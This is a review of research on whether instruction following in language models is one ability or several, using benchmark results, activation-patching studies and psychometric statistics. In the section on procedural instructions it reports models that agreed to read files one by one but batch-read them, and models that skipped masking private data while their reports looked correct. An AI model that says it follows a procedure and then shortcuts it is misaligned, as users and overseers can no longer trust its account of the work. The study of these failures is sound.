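In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied how a model represents an instruction. They gave short tasks to versions of the open model OLMo 2 with 1 and 7 billion parameters. In these tasks, the correct answer for a word depends on the instruction. For an adjective, it might be the comparative or the opposite.

To find where the model stores the instruction, Bigoulaeva and colleagues copied activations from one run into another. The first prompt contained an instruction and a word, and the second contained the same word with a filler token in place of the instruction. They replaced the filler token's activations with those from the last token of the instruction. The correct answer then moved up the model's ranking of possible next words, so those activations, which they call instruction vectors, carry much of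 the instruction.

Copying two layers at once often helped more than the sum of the effects of copying each alone. Methods that test one direction or layer at a time can therefore miss parts of a shared mechanism that work only in combination. Linear probes have a similar limitation. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe predicted a reasoning model's success with an AUROC of 0.64, while a small neural network reached 0.76 from the same kind of activations.

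Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced which attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) were active for each instruction. The active heads were nearly the same across instructions in the first two layers and diverged in later layers. In their account, the model builds a representation of any instruction in much the same way, and that representation determines which components carry out the task. Pretrained models already form these representations, but the representations select components only after instruction tuning. This fits Hewitt and colleagues' finding that pretrained models can match requests with responses but rarely produce the matching response.

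If this account is right, models use a shared mechanism to read instructions and separate ones to carry them out. The evidence is still thin. The analysis of attention heads covers only the 1-billion-parameter models and tasks with very short answers, which don't require the tracking that a word limit does. The first layers of a model may also process all text the same way, in which case the shared mechanism has little to do with instructions.

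Most of the probing evidence comes from models that are small and old by current standards, and outsiders can't run these tests on commercial models whose weights are private. Among Rocchetti and Ferrara's three models, the general probe came closest to matching the specialist probes in the largest, Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models might share more of the mechanism across skills, but the three models also come from different developers, and Rocchetti and Ferrara attribute Llama's clearer signals to better organisation of separate skills.

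### Why mechanism does not settle measurement

Even a complete description of the mechanism inside each model would not show whether a single score for instruction following makes sense, because correlations between benchmarks depend on how models differ from one another.

A model can use the same mechanism to follow different kinds of instructions even if scores on those kinds are uncorrelated across models. Suppose that every model uses the same component to read instructions, and that it detects 95% of requirements in each model. The chance of meeting a word limit is then 0.95 times a model's skill at tracking length, and the chance of matching a tone is 0.95 times its skill with style. If those two skills are unrelated across models, the scores are too. Every response depends on the shared component, but it works equally well in every model, so it can't explain why one model scores higher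 than another.

Scores can also be highly correlated when the mechanisms behind them are separate. One set of components might track length and another control tone, but in Epoch AI's contingent world the two scores would still rise together because developers work on both skills.

Knowing the mechanism helps predict when a correlation will last. If two scores rise together because the same component limits both, improving that component should raise both in any model, including one with an unusual training history. If they rise together only because of what developers choose to train, the correlation could disappear, and a general score based on past models would then be misleading for comparing new ones.

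## Does obeying stated constraints go with inferring goals and using context?

Most of the benchmarks compared so far give the model explicit instructions. If instruction following in the wider sense depends on a single ability, models that are good at meeting stated constraints should also be good at inferring unstated goals and using context from earlier in a conversation.

### Goals that a user only hints at

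To test goal inference, researchers need a user who has a definite goal and doesn't state it in full. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserBench*, simulate such a user with GPT-4o. The user is planning a trip. In one of the simpler tasks, they might need a flight and a hotel and have two preferences about each. The task runs as follows:

1. The user gives the basic details of the trip and says which bookings they need, but mentions none of the preferences.
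2. The model can search a database. If it enters the right details, such as the destination and date, it gets a list of options, most of which don't suit this user.
3. The model can also ask the user questions. A question about a relevant part of the trip brings out one preference, as a hint. A user who wants a direct flight, for example, might say that their schedule is tight and they like to keep transit time short.
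4. If the conversation goes several turns without progress, the user volunteers a hint.
5. Within 20 turns, the model picks one option for each part of the trip. The best-value suitable option earns 1 point, any other suitable option earns 0.8, and the rest earn nothing.

The score is the average over the parts of the trip, so the best flight with an unsuitable hotel scores 0.5.

None of the 11 models did well. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.33, but it may have had an advantage because it also wrote the options and played the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.32 and 0.31, and the other eight scored between 0.13 and 0.21. No model uncovered more than 26% of the preferences by asking. Across the models, this share correlates at 0.93 with the final score. This is some evidence that the score depends on finding out what the user wants, although a more capable model could be better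 at both asking and choosing.

The low scores are close to what guessing would produce. UserBench's statistics list one best option, three other correct ones, ten wrong ones and five irrelevant ones, apparently for each part of the trip. A model that searched properly and then picked at random would choose a correct option 4 times in 19, or 21% of the time. Eight of the 11 models scored 22% or less.

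In a second setting, models could list several options for each part of the trip, and only the best one counted. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, though it asked about only 13% of the preferences. A model can do well here by offering a long list, so the single-choice results measure goal inference better.

UserBench's main results don't include IFEval or IFBench scores, so they can't show whether goal inference correlates with following stated constraints. The nearest substitute is to take scores for the same models from another study. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports IFEval accuracy for three of UserBench's 11 models.

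| Model | IFEval (%) | UserBench score | Preferences brought out by asking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9 | 0.125 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 90.2 | 0.206 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 0.159 | 8.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the best of the three on IFEval but the worst of all 11 models on UserBench. This is very weak evidence for separate skills, because all three models belong to the group that did no better than guessing, so differences between them may have little to do with understanding the user. Gemini chose a suitable option only 8% of the time, far less often than a random pick would, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. It also overtook Llama when the models could list several options.

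So it is still unclear how goal inference relates to IFEval scores. To find out, researchers would need to test a few dozen models on both IFEval and a goal-inference test on which most of them score above chance.

### An instruction against a pattern of earlier replies

There is more evidence on context use. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests whether models keep following an instruction when the rest of the conversation goes against it. In one version, the user asks the model to answer every question with "USA". Up to 50 factual questions follow, each with the reply "EU", which the researchers wrote in advance. The user then asks a new question, and the model answers it itself.

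They ran 13 models on 16 instructions, and the main results cover 13 of those instructions. Five require a fixed phrase, such as "USA". The other eight require a task, such as translating each question into Russian when all the earlier replies are in French. Each model had 420 trials per instruction, with 35 sets of questions at each of 12 conversation lengths. The table shows how often some of the models followed the instruction, averaged over all lengths.

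| Model | Fixed phrases (%) | Tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 67 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 (no reasoning) | 10 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 19 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 32 |

Compliance ranged from 1% to 99% with the fixed phrases and from 4% to 70% with tasks. Nearly all the models followed the instruction after one contrary reply, but with fixed phrases, most had switched to the pattern of the contrary replies by the third one. The two compliance rates correlate at 0.68 across the 13 models, so models that complied more with one kind of instruction tended to comply more with the other.

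Camassa and Shiller compared these rates with scores on IFBench and GPQA, a set of science questions, but not with IFEval. They describe compliance as largely uncorrelated with standard capability benchmarks. For fixed phrases, neither correlation was statistically significant. For tasks, the correlations were 0.55 with IFBench and 0.35 with GPQA, neither quite significant.

With only 13 models, a non-significant correlation is weak evidence that there is no relation. The 95% interval around the correlation of 0.55 runs from about 0 to 0.84, so the data are compatible with anything from no relation to a strong one. IFBench also predicts compliance better than GPQA does (0.55 versus 0.35), as we would expect if following instructions were a distinct ability, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

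A model's scores on the two kinds of test can differ widely. In the *Benchmark²* results, Llama 3.1 70B met the constraints in only 32% of IFBench prompts. Yet it scored 89% with fixed phrases, second of the 13 models, and followed the task instructions 57% of the time.

### Reading the pattern as a message

Answering "USA" takes no skill, so a model that answers "EU" presumably could have complied. Compliance also depended on what the phrase said. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 87% of the time when the phrase was true or expressed a liking for being helpful, and 6% when it was false or expressed the opposite. Letting models reason before answering raised compliance from 2% to 68% for Hermes 4 with fixed phrases, and from 57% to 92% for GPT-5.2 with tasks. These differences look more like changes in what a model tends to do than in what it can do.

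Training affected this tendency too. Camassa and Shiller compared versions of the open model OLMo 3.1 32B from three stages of training. Preference training raised compliance with the task instructions from 4% to 22%. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Pyatkin and colleagues used to raise IFEval and IFBench scores, did not raise compliance further. If OLMo's rewards included some for meeting constraints, then practice in meeting constraints did not help the model keep following an instruction under pressure.

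The test is also harder to interpret than its scoring suggests, because a model that copies the pattern is using the context. In one case, the user had asked for translations into Russian, but the 43 previous replies were in French. Hermes 4 reasoned at length about the mismatch, concluded that the user had probably meant French, and answered in French. This may not be a bad guess, since a human assistant whose employer had accepted 43 French translations without complaint might think the same. The answer is scored as a failure to follow instructions, but it is at least an attempt to infer the user's goal.

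Not every failure has such an explanation. Hermes 4 identified the earlier "EU" replies as mistakes and planned to answer "USA" from then on, but still answered "EU". Camassa and Shiller suggest that components which copy repeated tokens can outweigh the rest of the model. In a follow-up with three models, short answers of varied meaning (classifying each question as science or humanities) were about as easy to override as fixed phrases. Longer and more varied replies, such as random facts about animals, were harder to override, even when they were unrelated to the question.

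The experiment therefore sets an instruction against other information in the context, so a model can score low by paying too much attention to that information or too little to the instruction. A low score doesn't show that a model is bad at using context in ordinary conversations. MultiChallenge, the conversation benchmark that Mehta and colleagues used after training, is closer to ordinary use. On that benchmark, training on single requests helped much more with remembering instructions than with using remembered facts, which suggests that using context may involve more than one skill.

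### Instructions in a document

Instructions can also come from documents, as they often do for coding agents. Companies write files called "skills" that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of job. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) generated about 1,000 tasks from 500 skills and ran 19 combinations of model and agent software on them.

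One skill is about the company Hugging Face replacing an old command-line tool with a new one called "hf". The task is to repair a script that no longer works. One set of criteria covers the goal, such as whether the repaired script exists and downloads the right model. The other covers the skill's instructions, such as whether the old tool's name is gone from the script and whether each step uses the new command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores the work out of 100 on each set. The agent is never shown the criteria, but in the main condition it is told that a relevant skill is available.

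With the skill, 14 of the 19 models scored above 90 for reaching the goal. Their scores for following the skill's instructions were lower and varied much more, from 88 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 60 for Kimi K2.6. Several models were 20 to 30 points behind the strongest ones at following instructions, and two small Nemotron models scored even lower.

The difference between the two kinds of score doesn't show that reaching goals and following instructions are separate abilities. Shaposhnikov and colleagues say the goals were too easy to tell the best models apart. The two scores also have a correlation of 0.92 across the 19 models, and 0.91 without the Nemotron models. The same judge scored the same work on both, which may have raised the correlation, but such a high figure makes it unlikely that the two abilities are unrelated.

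However, some models that do equally well without a skill use one very differently. The table compares three models run in the same agent software.

| Model | Goal, without skill | Instructions, without skill | Goal, with skill | Instructions, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.3 | 48.7 | 92.0 | 60.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.8 | 49.0 | 97.0 | 85.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 90.3 | 51.2 | 97.2 | 85.0 |

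Without the skill, an agent can satisfy the instruction criteria only by happening to do things the skill's way. All three models did so about half the time, and they were almost equally good at reaching the goal. With the skill, Sonnet and GLM gained more than 30 points on the instruction criteria, while Kimi gained 11. The models' ability to do the job and their existing habits were nearly the same to begin with, so neither can explain that difference. With about 1,000 tasks per model, it is also far too large to be chance.

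This is good evidence that models differ in how much they use written instructions, apart from how capable they are at the task. But it concerns only one unusual model, and Shaposhnikov and colleagues suggest that Kimi may have lacked relevant training data. They didn't report IFEval or IFBench scores, so we can't tell whether Kimi would also be weak at meeting short constraints stated in a prompt.

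### When the instruction is to get it wrong

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, argue more directly that the abilities are separate. They gave five sizes of Qwen3.5 ordinary tasks, both with a normal instruction and with one that goes against the usual aim. With the second kind, the model had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to a sum.

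Their main measure counts only questions that the model answers correctly under the normal instruction:

failure rate = questions answered correctly under both instructions / questions answered correctly under the normal one.

A model that ignores the unusual instruction completely has a failure rate of 100%. The table gives results for a reading-comprehension test and a set of short informal texts, averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

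| Model size | Reading: accuracy (%) | Reading: failure rate (%) | Sentiment: accuracy (%) | Sentiment: failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70 | 96 | 88 | 96 |
| 2 billion | 81 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 billion | 91 | 81 | 90 | 29 |
| 9 billion | 93 | 25 | 89 | 20 |
| 27 billion | 95 | 4 | 90 | 3 |

The smallest model recognised the sentiment of 88% of the texts but almost never reversed it on request. Farajidizaji and Raina conclude that doing a task and following an instruction are distinct abilities that need separate scores.

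Farajidizaji and Raina are right that accuracy alone would hide this failure, but harder items would produce the same results. To follow the unusual instruction, a model has to work out the right answer and then change it, which is one more step than the normal instruction requires. They also turned off the models' reasoning and, for the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, took the answer from the first token, so a small model had to do both steps at once.

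Better evidence of two abilities would be models reversing their order from one measure to the other, but that is unlikely here because all the models come from one family and differ mainly in size. The closest example is MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, on which the 27-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the 9-billion one (97% against 78%) but also had a higher failure rate (18% against 5%). This happened clearly on only one of the nine datasets.

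For arithmetic, the failure rate also misses cases where a model doesn't follow the instruction but returns neither the original answer nor its double. A low rate therefore shows only that the model stopped giving the usual answer.

The wording of the instruction strongly affected whether mid-sized models followed it. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. A spread that large is only possible if the model almost always complied with one wording and mostly failed with another. So the model could reverse its answer, but it didn't always interpret the instruction as asking it to.

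### When constraints get in the way of the task

Farajidizaji and Raina used instructions that changed what counts as a good answer. Qi and colleagues instead added constraints that should have changed nothing. They first had each of 21 models solve problems in mathematics, coding and multi-step question answering. From each correct solution, they derived five constraints that it already met, one each for length, keywords, style, method and structure. If a model had solved a problem with a pair of equations, for instance, the method constraint might ask for a pair of equations. The model then received the problem again with the constraints attached. The resulting measure, SustainScore, is

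problems solved again with the constraints / problems solved without them.

A model that could handle both demands would score close to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 91%, and the lowest score was 64%. The drop was often largest in coding. GPT-4.1 mini met 91% of IFEval's constraints but solved only 51% of its coding problems a second time.

The paper lists IFEval accuracy, ordinary task accuracy and SustainScore for all 21 models, which makes it possible to calculate how the three relate. IFEval correlates at 0.85 with task accuracy but only at 0.55 with SustainScore. Task accuracy and SustainScore correlate at 0.74. With task accuracy held fixed, the partial correlation of IFEval and SustainScore is

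(0.55 − 0.85 × 0.74) / √[(1 − 0.85²) × (1 − 0.74²)] = −0.22,

or −0.24 without rounding the correlations first, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.2.

So once we know how good a model is at the tasks, its IFEval score doesn't detectably help us predict whether it can still do them under constraints. This is a problem for the view that IFEval measures a broad ability to follow instructions, since Goldstein and colleagues define instruction following as keeping to the constraints while still doing the task.

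Two features of the data may have lowered the correlation. Twelve of the 21 models have IFEval scores between 87% and 94%, so range restriction applies here too. Each model's SustainScore also covers only the problems that model had solved, and stronger models had solved harder ones.

The constraints may also cause less of the drop than it seems. Qi and colleagues reworded the mathematics problems to make them as long as the constrained versions, without adding any constraints. The six models tested solved about 95% of the reworded problems again, compared with 89% when the constraints were present. Qi and colleagues call the effect of rewording negligible, but it is about half of the total drop. A model may solve a problem once partly through luck, and any change to the prompt can then make it fail.

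Solving the problem and obeying the constraints seem to interfere with each other. The constraints come from the model's own solution, so each is possible to meet. Telling the models to prioritize the correct solution over the constraints hardly changed the results, so they probably hadn't misjudged which was more important. In failed attempts, the models also paid more attention to the constraint's tokens, especially towards the end of the response. This attention may have interfered with the reasoning, or the models may have turned to the constraints after their reasoning had already gone wrong. Some failures were less serious, such as a correct answer without its unit.

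The same study contains a case of literal compliance that defeats the user's purpose. Qi and colleagues required solutions to mathematics problems to include between 1 and 16 keywords. Eight models met more than 94% of these constraints on average, but gave the right answer only 84% of the time. If both figures count whole responses, at least one response in ten contained all the keywords and a wrong answer. Such a response would get full marks on IFEval, although the keywords are worthless to the user without the right answer.

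### Instructions about how to do the work

Sometimes the user cares about the procedure as well as the result. An auditor may need an assistant to open 50 files one at a time, because a batch summary could miss the error the audit is meant to find. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026), a single-author preprint, examined such instructions by comparing what six models said they would do with the log of the tools they used.

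Shin's main result is that no model complied in any of 60 sessions with the default wording, even though in many of them the model had agreed to the procedure. But Shin summarises the default wording as "check these files". If the prompt contained no clearer instruction, reading the files in one batch was a reasonable way to check them, and the 0% compliance rate is not evidence of disobedience.

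When the prompt explicitly forbade batch reading, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini complied 100% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 93%, Mistral Small 90%, Llama 3.3 70B 10% and GPT-4o 0%. In other sessions with the default wording, a single corrective message made the models comply in all 30 cases. Removing the batch tools raised average compliance from 0% to 75%. Most of the models could evidently follow the procedure but took a shortcut when one was available.

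Compliance also depended on the kind of procedure. When told to, models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time, but masked private data before analysing it only 4% of the time. Shin suggests that training rewards the text a model produces, not the steps behind it, so models learn the procedures that improve the text and skip the rest. This is plausible, because giving reasons makes a report look better and masking data doesn't. But Shin did not test the explanation by training models with different rewards, and masking data before analysing it may also just be harder.

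Skipping a step like this defeats the user's purpose in a way that is hard to see. The model has handled private data that the user wanted masked first, but its final analysis may still be correct, and a benchmark that scores only the response would pass it. When nine people judged the sessions from the text alone, the majority didn't correctly identify any of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed the procedure.

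Two of Shin's models were also in the pattern experiment, and they ranked in the opposite order there. Llama 3.3 70B kept to its instruction 99% of the time against a pattern of fixed phrases, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 2% of the time. In Shin's test, where the instruction was to read files one by one, Gemini complied in 93% of cases and Llama in 10%. Shin ran only ten sessions per model, but these gaps are far too large to be chance. Both instructions were explicit, and a single ability to follow instructions cannot by itself explain the reversal.

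The reversal may have a simpler cause than two kinds of obedience. When Shin removed the batch tools, leaving no shortcut, Llama still followed the procedure only 24% of the time. Shin takes this as a sign that a preference for delegating is partly built into the model, but Llama may also have had trouble making 50 separate tool calls in a row. If so, the file-reading test measured Llama's skill with tools more than its willingness to follow instructions.

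## What a general instruction-following score could mean

Companies and leaderboards will probably keep publishing single scores for instruction following because one number is convenient. What a reader can learn from that number depends on which of the three views is right.

If the scores mostly reflect general capability, a separate instruction-following score adds little to a general index of model performance. A model that did unexpectedly well on an instruction test for its general capability would usually have been lucky or trained on similar prompts.

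If instruction following is one distinct ability, a single score makes sense. The choice of tests should matter little, as long as each depends strongly on that ability. A second score, adjusted for general capability, would show how well a model follows instructions compared with equally capable models.

If format compliance, goal inference and context use are separate skills, reporting a score for each is most informative. An average of the three would be a composite index, and someone would have to choose the weights.

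### How weights decide the ranking

Suppose that two models take tests of all three skills.

| Model | Format | Goals | Context | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.750 | 0.830 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.773 | 0.784 |

B leads on equal weights, and A leads when format counts for 60% of the total. The difference between them is

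A − B = 0.15 × format weight − 0.20 × goals weight − 0.02 × context weight.

If goals and context have equal weight, A leads whenever the format weight is above 42%. The scores give no basis for choosing between a format weight of 40% and one of 45%.

Changing the weights can change the order only because each model is ahead on at least one score, which would seldom happen if one ability determined all three. So a rough check on any published total is to recalculate it with several reasonable sets of weights and count how many pairs of models change places.

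A test's stated weight may also differ from its actual influence on the ranking. If all the models score between 90% and 95% on format and between 30% and 70% on goals, an equal average of the two ranks them mostly by goals, because format can change a model's average by at most 2.5 points and goals can change it by up to 20. Standardising the scores first gives both tests the same influence, but it magnifies the noise in the format scores, where chance accounts for more of the small gaps between models.

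An average also lets a high score on one skill offset a low score on another, which may not suit the user. If a request needs all three skills and success on each is independent, the chance of a good response is the product of the three scores. This is 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.40 for A and 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.72 = 0.46 for B. B is therefore the better choice for such requests, although A leads on the format-heavy average.

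The category scores behind a real total can be at least as uneven. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka lists the results of Mistral Large 4 on a general index with four equally weighted categories. Its total was 26.0, but each category score was more than five points away from that: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for a general category.

### How much of a total comes from one factor

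A statistic called omega hierarchical shows how far a total score reflects a single factor. Zinbarg, Yovel and colleagues (2006), in *Estimating Generalizability to a Latent Variable*, define it as the share of the variance in the total score that comes from a factor common to all the tests. For standardised tests that fit a bifactor model,

omega hierarchical = (sum of the general loadings)² / variance of the total score.

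Its square root is the correlation between the total score and the general factor.

Take six tests, two for each skill, with general loadings of 0.6 and specific loadings of 0.5. The variance of the total has three parts:

- The general factor contributes (6 × 0.6)² = 12.96.
- Each skill contributes (2 × 0.5)² = 1, so the three skills contribute 3.
- The error variance of each test is 1 − 0.6² − 0.5² = 0.39, so the six errors contribute 2.34.

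The total variance is 18.30, and omega hierarchical is 12.96 / 18.30 = 0.71.

Suppose instead that the tests have general loadings of 0.4 and specific loadings of 0.65. The general factor then contributes 5.76 to the variance in the total, the three skills 5.07 and the errors about 2.51. Omega hierarchical falls to 5.76 / 13.34 = 0.43, so the general factor accounts for less than half of the variance.

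The reliability of the total hardly changes. A related statistic, omega, which counts both the general and specific factors as true variation, is 0.87 for the first set of tests and 0.81 for the second. In both cases, if the same models took similar tests of the same three skills, their totals would fall in much the same order. But reliability shows only that a total is not mostly noise. The three separate skills account for nearly half of the total's true variation in the second case, compared with about a fifth in the first.

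Zinbarg and colleagues warn that when omega is high but omega hierarchical is low, it is unclear which part of the total accounts for its relation to anything else, and people with very different profiles can get the same score. They recommend reporting subscale scores instead, or removing tests that don't load on the main factor. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)*, a study of mental health measures, gives a rule of thumb that omega hierarchical values above 0.50 are acceptable and values above 0.75 are preferable. By that rule, only the total in the first example is acceptable, although these cut-offs are conventions from research on people.

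The same calculation for a single skill shows whether a profile is worth publishing. In the first example, the skill's own factor accounts for 31% of the variance in its two-test score and the general factor for 45%, so the profile would partly repeat the total. In the second, the skill's own factor accounts for 53% and the general factor for 20%, so the profile would repeat less of the total.

A one-factor model can overstate the general factor. Fitted to the second set of tests, it would give each test a loading of about 0.49 instead of 0.4, because it has to treat what pairs of tests share as if all six shared it. It would put the general factor's share of the total at 66%, when the true figure is 43%. Zinbarg and colleagues compared seven ways of estimating omega hierarchical on simulated data and advise against relying on the first factor or component alone. The factor that Haznitrama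 and colleagues found to explain 75% of the variation comes from a one-factor solution. Their check on the number of factors supported a single factor, but the 75% could still include variation that only some of their ten benchmarks share.

A high omega hierarchical for a set of instruction tests would also not show what the general factor is. Suppose that in the first example every test has a loading of 0.5 on general capability and 0.33 on a distinct ability to follow instructions. Together, these would produce the same correlations as a single factor with a loading of 0.6. Of the 71% of variance that seemed to come from one source, 49 points would come from general capability and 22 from the distinct ability. Researchers can separate the two only by including tests of other things, such as mathematics and knowledge.

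### A score adjusted for general capability

An adjusted score tries to make that separation for each model:

adjusted score = instruction score − score expected from general capability.

If models with similar mathematics and knowledge scores average 80% on an instruction test, a model that scores 88% has an adjusted score of +8.

The case for adjusting is that equal scores can have different causes. Hardy and colleagues show that if a bifactor model is right, two language models can have the same score on every benchmark and still differ in their underlying abilities. Suppose a format score equals 0.6 × general factor + 0.5 × format skill. A model one standard deviation above average on the general factor and average on format skill gets 0.6, as does a model that is average on the general factor and 1.2 standard deviations above average on format skill. On a test of goal inference with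 the same loading on the general factor, we would expect the first model to score 0.6 above average and the second to score average.

The adjusted score is useful for studying training, because it shows which developers get better instruction following from equally capable models. It is a poor guide for choosing a model, because users have little reason to care whether a model's instruction following comes from its general capability or from training aimed at it. A weak model that scores 60% where 45% was expected has an adjusted score of +15, above the +8 of the model that scored 88%, but it fails far more often.

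Adjusting for general capability also makes scores less reliable. Suppose that an instruction score has a reliability of 0.90 and correlates at 0.85 with a perfect measure of general capability. Removing general capability leaves 1 − 0.85² = 0.28 of the original variance, including the 0.10 that is error. The reliability of the adjusted score is then about 0.64. With an imperfect measure of capability, some of the remaining variance would still reflect general capability.

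Replacing totals with estimated factors can greatly change the top of a ranking. Hardy and colleagues compared the Open LLM Leaderboard's ranking with a ranking on their general factor, which they estimated after allowing for differences between contributors and kinds of training. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the highest positions are very sensitive to noise. The factor ranking also has errors, so the result is stronger evidence that the exact order of the top models is unreliable than that the new order is right.

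### When an index is legitimate

An index can summarise how well a model meets a particular set of needs even if no single ability underlies it. Suppose a company's records show that success depends on format in 60% of its requests, on goals in 20% and on context in 20%. With those weights, A's score of 0.83 is a forecast that about 83 of every 100 requests will succeed. The company can justify the weights because they come from its own requests, and it can check the forecast against actual results. Weights could also reflect how serious each kind of failure is.

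The forecast holds only for that mix of requests. If the company starts using the model to answer customers, and goals then account for 60% of requests and format for 20%, A's expected success rate drops to 69% while B's stays at 78%. The drop can't be predicted from the old total alone, because the total doesn't show where A is weak.

An index also can't predict how a model will handle a kind of instruction that the index leaves out, since nothing connects the missing skill to the included ones. It can't predict how improving one skill will affect the others, either. Both predictions require a common cause, or at least a correlation known to be stable.

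The history of IFBench shows how much such totals depend on editorial choices. Ai2, which made IFBench, reports that the benchmarking organisation Artificial Analysis had added it to its widely read Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score for overall capability. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from the index because it no longer distinguished the leading models well enough, though it still runs the test. The explicit weight of instruction following in the total fell to zero because the test had become too easy to be useful in a ranking, not because users' needs had changed.

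Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* for version 5.0.1 of the index lists nine tests in four categories, with each category weighted 25%. The list no longer includes the June version's most heavily weighted test, which counted for 20%. Because the total is an index, replacing its tests changes what it means, so totals from different versions aren't comparable.

Instruction following still affects the index indirectly. In one of the nine tests, a model automates tasks across business software and scores zero on any task where it breaks a rule. In another, it has to save its work under the exact file name requested. A model that didn't follow these instructions would lose points on both tests, but a reader couldn't tell from the total whether it had failed to follow instructions or to do the work. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the index may not apply directly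 to every use case.

### Predicting success with new combinations of instructions

A score that measures a real ability should predict results that were not used to calculate the score or set its weights. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tests a limited version of this. It introduces two benchmarks. ManyIFEval adds one to ten compatible IFEval-style instructions to the same 216 writing tasks, and StyleMBPP adds up to six style rules, such as a maximum line length, to 500 short Python problems. Programs check whether each instruction was followed. Harada and colleagues ran both benchmarks on ten models, and for six of them tried to predict how often the model would follow all the instructions in a prompt.

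The simplest method multiplies a model's success rates on the individual instructions, measured one at a time. On ManyIFEval, its average error was 21 percentage points for prompts with five instructions and 34 points for prompts with ten. GPT-4o, for example, followed a single instruction 94% of the time. If it kept that rate and its successes were independent, it would follow all ten instructions 54% of the time, but it did so only 21% of the time. Most of the shortfall came from a drop in its success rate on each instruction to 85% when there were ten, since 0.85 to the tenth power is about 20%.

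A logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the number of instructions, did much better. Its average error was 4 points for prompts with five instructions and 2 points for prompts with ten. Only the five-instruction prompts properly test unseen combinations on ManyIFEval, because Harada and colleagues used different combinations for fitting and testing on those prompts. Adding information about which instructions each prompt contained reduced the regression's error by only one point.

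The regression also predicted results for lists longer than any in its data, but its errors grew with the difference in length. Its average error for ten instructions was 3 points with data on up to nine, and 15 points with data on up to five, where the error also varied widely between models. On StyleMBPP, predictions for six rules from data on up to three had a correlation of only 0.28 with the actual results.

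These results show that the effect of adding instructions is fairly regular within one model and one kind of task. They are weaker evidence for a single ability than they may seem, because the same 15 types of instruction appear in both the fitting and test data, and the predictions are averages over many prompts. Differences between instructions mostly cancel out in such averages, which may be why the regression worked without information about which instructions were used. A test for a common ability would have to leave out a whole type of instruction, such as limits on length, and predict performance on it from performance on the others.

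Predicting code scores from text scores is a harder test, and models with similar text scores differ on code. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B all score between 84% and 86% on IFEval. The table shows how often these three and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed every instruction, and how many of the individual rules they followed on StyleMBPP.

| Model | All ten instructions, text (%) | All six rules, code (%) | Individual rules, code (%) |
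|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48 | 1 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 68 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 | 1 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2 | 11 | 69 |

Claude is far ahead of GPT-4o on text and far behind on code. Much of the difference comes from one rule, which limits lines of code to 79 characters. Claude followed it 97% of the time when it was the only rule, but only 2% of the time when there were five others. A response must follow all six rules to pass, so breaking this one reduced Claude's score to almost zero.

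How strongly instruction following in text correlates with instruction following in code depends on the scoring. Across the ten models, the Spearman correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.37 if every instruction must be met and 0.69 if each instruction counts separately. Both figures come from the same data, and ten models are too few to tell which is closer to the truth.

### A study that could decide the matter

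Studies so far have covered either thousands of models with one instruction test or a handful of related models with many. A better study would start with several tests for each skill. Zinbarg and colleagues note that a statistical model with a general factor and group factors needs at least three tests in each group unless researchers add further assumptions, so the two tests per skill in the worked example would be too few. Four tests each of format, goals and context would exceed that minimum.

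Each skill also needs more than one scoring method, so that agreement between tests can't come from a shared grader. This is possible even for goal inference. A program can check whether a model booked the flight that suits a simulated user's hidden preferences, and people can judge whether a reply to a vague request was what the requester wanted. Judge models need to be checked before they are used. When Harada and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge on prompts with five instructions, it marked 82% of responses as meeting all five, while programs marked 57%.

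The same models would take tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding, with lenient rules for finding the answer in a response, so that poor formatting costs nothing there. The scores would then fit an equation with five parts:

score = a × general capability + b × instruction following + c × skill + d × scoring method + error.

If general capability explains nearly everything, b and c will be close to zero. If instruction following is a distinct ability, b will be substantial on tests of all three skills. If the skills are separate, c will be substantial and b small. The analysis would include each language model's size, where public, as a cause of general capability and possibly of the other abilities, as in the statistical model that Kearns proposes.

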